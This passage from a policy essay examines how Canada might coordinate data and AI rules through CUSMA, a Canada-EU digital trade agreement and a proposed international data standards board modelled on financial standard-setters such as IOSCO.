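His only known comment on changing the chapter in a review, also in the Brookings paper, concerns Article 19.17. This article largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He feared that if all three countries made platforms liable under national law, Meta might serve Americans from Canada and Canadians from the United States to stay protected. The governments would then have to remove the article in a future review.

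That review began on 1 July 2026, and the United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister LeBlanc following trilateral CUSMA joint review meeting* (2026), CUSMA stays in force until 2036, and the three countries can extend it for another 16 years at any time. Without an extension, they review it every year. Canada suspended its talks with Washington in August, and ICPA reported that nothing in the digital chapter had changed by 18 October. The American government is taking comments for the 2027 review until 12 January.

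AI may come up there. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has asked for an AI annex to CUSMA. According to Rahimian Bajgiran, the annex would stop governments from requiring companies to disclose a system's inner workings, including its model weights, as a condition of selling it. ICPA had found no formal government proposal on weights. Rahimian Bajgiran wants Canada to ask instead for written confirmation that the existing exceptions cover non-discriminatory rules for high-risk AI. If the industry's version prevailed, Canada could no longer require the vendor of a loan-scoring system to disclose the system's weights before selling it.

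## Which institutions could coordinate data and AI rules

A trade panel deciding whether a privacy rule goes too far has no agreed international standard to compare it with. Finance has such standards, and Leblond notes in his CEPR chapter that CETA, Canada's trade agreement with the EU, refers to them as a benchmark for judging whether a government's financial regulation is justified. He wants the same for data. The single data area he and Aaronson have proposed would have an international board to write the rules and check that members follow them.

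### The single data area

In 2019 Aaronson and Leblond suggested that Canada build the single data area with the EU, Japan and the United States. It would cover personal and non-personal data. Canada could not, for example, relax its consent rules to attract AI companies unless the other members agreed.

Leblond allows some national differences, since his chapter accepts rules that are "common (or equivalent)". This makes the data area resemble the EU's adequacy system. The main difference is that the EU decides on adequacy by itself, whereas members of the data area would assess one another through a board on which each had a vote.

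By 2025, Leblond and Camilleri wanted Canada and the EU to start the area by themselves and admit other countries later. They no longer named the United States as a founder, and said it had returned to a free-market approach to AI under the second Trump administration. They saw the GDPR as a model that people trust, and accepted that Canada would have to move closer to it.

The legal basis changed too. In 2021 Leblond wanted the data area to develop outside trade agreements, which he considered poor tools for governing data. In the 2025 brief, he and Camilleri base it on a trade agreement. They do not explain the change, but they were answering a government consultation on such an agreement. CIGI (2022) had already published a policy brief suggesting that Canada could use CUSMA, CETA or the CPTPP to launch a "single data zone" among like-minded countries.

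Leblond and Camilleri propose joint Canada-EU committees that would develop standards, meet about four times a year and publish an annual report on their results. They do not say who would sit on these committees. If the members were trade officials, the committees would lack the distance from politics that Leblond values in financial regulators.

### The Canada-EU agreement

Canada and the EU opened talks on a digital trade agreement in Toronto on 5 March 2026 and concluded them in Montreal on 30 October. According to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026), the deal includes a framework for trusted data flows and prevents "unjustified restrictions" on them. Lawyers still have to check the text, and translators have to translate it into every EU language, before it goes to the Council and the European Parliament.

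Geist (2026), in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, does not expect the agreement's text to appear for months, but he thinks it will resemble the EU's two existing digital trade agreements. Canada began consulting on its own model agreement in 2022 but never published one, so the European version may become Canada's standard by default.

Judging by their announcements, Canada and the EU have not created a single data area. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) lists privacy first among the fields where Canada keeps its ability to regulate. If each side keeps its own privacy law, the trilemma still applies, and someone has to decide which restrictions are "unjustified". Neither side has announced a body to write common standards.

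Canada's adequacy status also remains uncertain, because the EU can withdraw it regardless of the trade agreement. If Canada lost it, a payroll company in Toronto with clients in France would need special contracts or other safeguards before it could receive their employees' records. Leblond and Camilleri expect such costs to be particularly hard on small firms. They wanted the agreement to reinforce Canada's commitment to strong privacy protection, but Ottawa would have to do this mostly through its own legislation.

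In 2021 Leblond wrote that Canada would face strong pressure to join the American data realm. In 2026, after trade talks with the United States collapsed, the Canadian government turned to Europe instead. Geist (2026) warned in *Elbows Up With Europe Too* that this would replace one source of pressure on Canadian digital policy with another.

He made the point more sharply in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (2026) by imagining that Washington had set Europe's conditions for cloud companies. Canada would have to keep its cloud market open and limit any "Buy Canadian" policy for government cloud services. The United States would set the standard for Canadian privacy law and could revoke the deal if it decided that Canada fell short. In exchange, Canadian companies could bid for sensitive American government contracts if they kept the data and staff in the United States. At the Montreal summit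 a few weeks later, according to *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281* (Geist, 2026), the leaders promised access to each other's cloud and AI markets.

Leblond's and Geist's views are closer than they may seem. Leblond accepts some loss of independence but wants Canada to have a say in the common rules. Canada would have little say under an agreement that follows Europe's template and leaves adequacy decisions to Europe.

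The plan becomes harder still if the United States stays outside the data area. Members may then want Canada to stop European data from passing through to American companies with weaker obligations, but CUSMA limits Canada's right to restrict such transfers. Canada currently maintains both CUSMA and its EU adequacy status, but stricter common rules could bring the two into conflict.

Leblond and Camilleri see a similar problem with AI. They expect their rule on access to source code to be difficult for Canada, which would have to satisfy both the EU, with its AI Act, and the United States. Canada could probably do so if the agreement allowed inspections for specific investigations, as CUSMA does. It would find a European demand for routine access to every vendor's code much harder to accept.

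The area could eventually grow through the CPTPP. When the talks began, the two sides welcomed closer cooperation between the EU and the CPTPP countries, including on digital trade (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint statement*, 2026). The CPTPP includes Japan, one of the partners Aaronson and Leblond originally wanted.

### How financial standards spread

Leblond bases his data board on three organisations that write standards for finance. None of them can give orders to a government.

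The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which dates from 1974, brings together central bankers and bank supervisors, mostly from G20 countries. To change a standard, such as how much capital banks must hold, it publishes a proposal and invites comments from banks and other interested parties. Its members must then reach consensus, and each supervisor applies the result at home. National regulators do most of the work, so the committee needs a secretariat of only 17 people.

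The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London, has a larger expert staff and also publishes drafts for comment. The foundation that runs it reported that 144 of the 166 jurisdictions it had examined by 2021 required the board's standards for all or most listed companies and financial institutions.

The International Organisation of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members include securities regulators from 130 jurisdictions, offers the best example of how to put pressure on members. In 2002 it adopted an agreement on sharing information for investigations. Before a regulator could sign, IOSCO checked that the country's laws allowed the regulator to share the information. In 2010 IOSCO decided to draw up a watch list of members that had not applied to sign by 2013, and it later offered them help to change their laws. It then made signing a condition of membership,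 and regulators that had still not signed lost their votes and their places on committees. Leblond cites research that credits the agreement with changing members' domestic laws.

He draws on the legal scholar Chris Brummer to explain why regulators follow non-binding standards. They want to remain members in good standing, and public criticism of their supervision may make investors see their country as a risky place to do business.

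### The International Data Standards Board

On the Canada School of Public Service panel in 2020, Leblond compared data to climate change, which no country can deal with alone. He suggested that Canada agree on standards with "like-minded friends and allies" and invite others to adopt them. He said financial regulation was "maybe" the kind of model to aspire to.

His chapter the following year is more specific, proposing that national data protection authorities steer the board. A country without such an authority would have to create one before joining, with money and technical help from the board. The heads of the authorities would meet at least once a year to admit members, set priorities and impose sanctions, with one vote per country. An executive committee would write the standards. Its seats would depend on the value of members' data economies, with some adjustment for geographical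 balance. Consumers, workers and businesses would advise the committee, although Leblond was unsure how best to group them.

Suppose the board wrote a standard on the consent hospitals need before sharing scans. (The example is not Leblond's.) It would publish a draft, collect comments and adopt a final version, which Canada's privacy commissioner would apply. The board would regularly assess how well Canada enforced the standard and publish its findings. If Canadian hospitals kept sharing scans without consent, the board could issue a public warning or suspend Canada from its decision-making. Other members could stop sending health data to Canada while other data continued to flow. The final sanction would be expulsion.

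Leblond and Aaronson decided against giving this job to the WTO or the International Monetary Fund because they thought existing international organisations lacked the expertise. Bob Fay had proposed a "digital stability board" for both data and AI, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial standard-setters. Leblond doubted this was the best model because the Financial Stability Board has a small staff and answers to the G20's leaders, which gives it authority but limits its freedom.

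The comparison with finance works better for data than for AI. Bank supervisors can inspect banks, penalise them and restrict their business. Many data protection authorities can investigate companies too, but few countries have a regulator with similar powers over AI developers. An AI board based on the finance model would therefore have to wait for governments to create regulators to carry out its decisions.

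Even for data, the comparison with bank supervision has limits. Investors avoid countries with badly supervised banks because they could lose money there, but it is less clear who would avoid a country with poor data protection. Cutting the country off from data flows would be a stronger sanction, though it would also hurt companies in the countries that imposed it. Bank supervisors broadly agree that they want to prevent bank failures, while the three data realms disagree about the basic aims of data rules.

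Mark Schaan, the federal official who moderated the 2020 panel, raised another difficulty, that data members protected well among themselves might still leak to someone outside the group. He compared this to banning peeing in only one section of a swimming pool. Leblond replied that others were setting rules anyway, which did not answer the question. In his chapter, the board would write standards for data transmission, which could cover transfers to outsiders. But members would have to enforce these standards at their own borders, and for Canada that again raises the possible conflict with CUSMA.

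A trade panel might not follow the board's standards either. Leblond notes that a WTO panel in a dispute over Argentina's financial services declined to use international standards to assess Argentina's reasons for its measures. Canada and the EU could reduce this risk by stating in their agreement that a data rule based on the board's standards is justified.

### Applying the model to AI forums

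Leblond has not assessed the AI forums himself, but his design for the data board suggests what he would look for: detailed common standards, monitoring, consequences for members that fall short, and a way for new members to join. Applied to the AI forums, his criteria give these results:

| | G7 Hiroshima process | OECD with GPAI | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Eleven actions for developers of advanced AI | General principles for AI systems and governments | None; the scientific panel reports on evidence |
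| Monitoring | Companies describe their own practices | OECD compares policies and publishes the companies' reports | No checks on countries or companies |
| Consequences | None | None | None |
| New members | Friends Group supports the code but did not write it | Non-members can adopt the principles; GPAI includes six countries outside the OECD | Almost every country already belongs |

The Hiroshima code comes closest to a standard because it tells developers what to do. The OECD's review of answers from the first twenty organisations found that they assessed risks in many different ways and that tools for marking AI-made content were unevenly developed. The review is useful, but it does not show whether any company follows the code. No one audits the answers, so a company that describes its tests at length may look better than one that does more testing but describes it briefly.

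IOSCO checked whether countries had the necessary laws before it let their regulators sign its agreement. The G7 could do something similar by asking national regulators to verify companies' reports and publish the results. The G7 would also need to protect this work from changes in political interest. Leblond's concern about a board that answers to G20 leaders applies even more to the Hiroshima process, since AI governance had already become a lower priority for the G7 by 2025.

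Leblond has commented on the OECD's privacy guidelines, though not on its AI principles. He wrote that a single data area would go "much further" than the guidelines. He also thought that the "key principles" of privacy in CUSMA, which largely match the OECD's, were really general categories. The AI principles are similarly broad, so he might well say the same of them. But the OECD has permanent staff and experience in comparing national policies. It may have lacked expertise on data in 2019, but it is now better placed than the G7 to monitor any AI standards that governments agree on.

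The UN has the widest membership but no AI standards to monitor. CIGI's 2022 brief found no consensus for governing data through the UN, and the US vote against appointing the scientific panel suggests that agreement on AI would be difficult too.

Broad membership can also weaken the rules. China belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific trade agreement. Like the CPTPP, RCEP bans forced data localization and allows exceptions for legitimate public policy. But RCEP lets each government decide for itself whether an exception is necessary. Leblond presumes that China was behind this wording.

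### Small clubs and overlapping institutions

A group of like-minded countries can agree on stricter rules, but it leaves out many of the people those rules will affect. Leblond acknowledges in a footnote that financial standard-setters have often been clubs of regulators from wealthy countries that export their rules to everyone else. His board would help poorer countries join and give them a vote, but they would still have to adopt standards the founders had written. The countries with the largest data economies would also have the best chance of a seat on the executive committee.

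On the 2020 panel, Aaronson said a country like Senegal might have two AI labs and would need time to develop its own rules before negotiating international ones. A seat in GPAI or at the UN lets such a country take part earlier, though in forums with less power.

The absence of China or the United States would weaken AI standards more than accounting standards, because a dangerous model from a country outside the group could harm people in every country inside it. Voluntary standards among middle powers would do little about that risk unless the leading developers followed them. Accounting standards spread to most of the world even though the United States never required them for its own companies, and a Canadian investor benefits from clear Canadian accounts whether or not American companies use the same standards. Political rivals can sometimes cooperate on technical rules, however, as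 China's finance ministry has a seat on the body that oversees the accounting board's trustees.

Several overlapping institutions therefore seem more likely than a single one. Political scientists call this a regime complex, in which different bodies deal with parts of the same problem and none is in charge of the others. Finance already works roughly this way, with separate standard-setters for banking, securities, insurance and accounting. For AI, the UN panel could assess the evidence, the OECD could monitor companies, a smaller group of regulators could write stricter standards, and a single data area could deal with the data.

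Leblond's complaint about the digital noodle bowl is a reason for caution, because overlapping bodies can make conflicting demands. The financial standard-setters limit this risk by specialising, whereas the G7 and the OECD both have principles for the same AI systems. The G7 has avoided some duplication by letting the OECD run its reporting framework. National regulators could reduce duplication further by accepting the same reports as a starting point for their own inspections, so that a developer would not have to describe its safety tests separately to each regulator.
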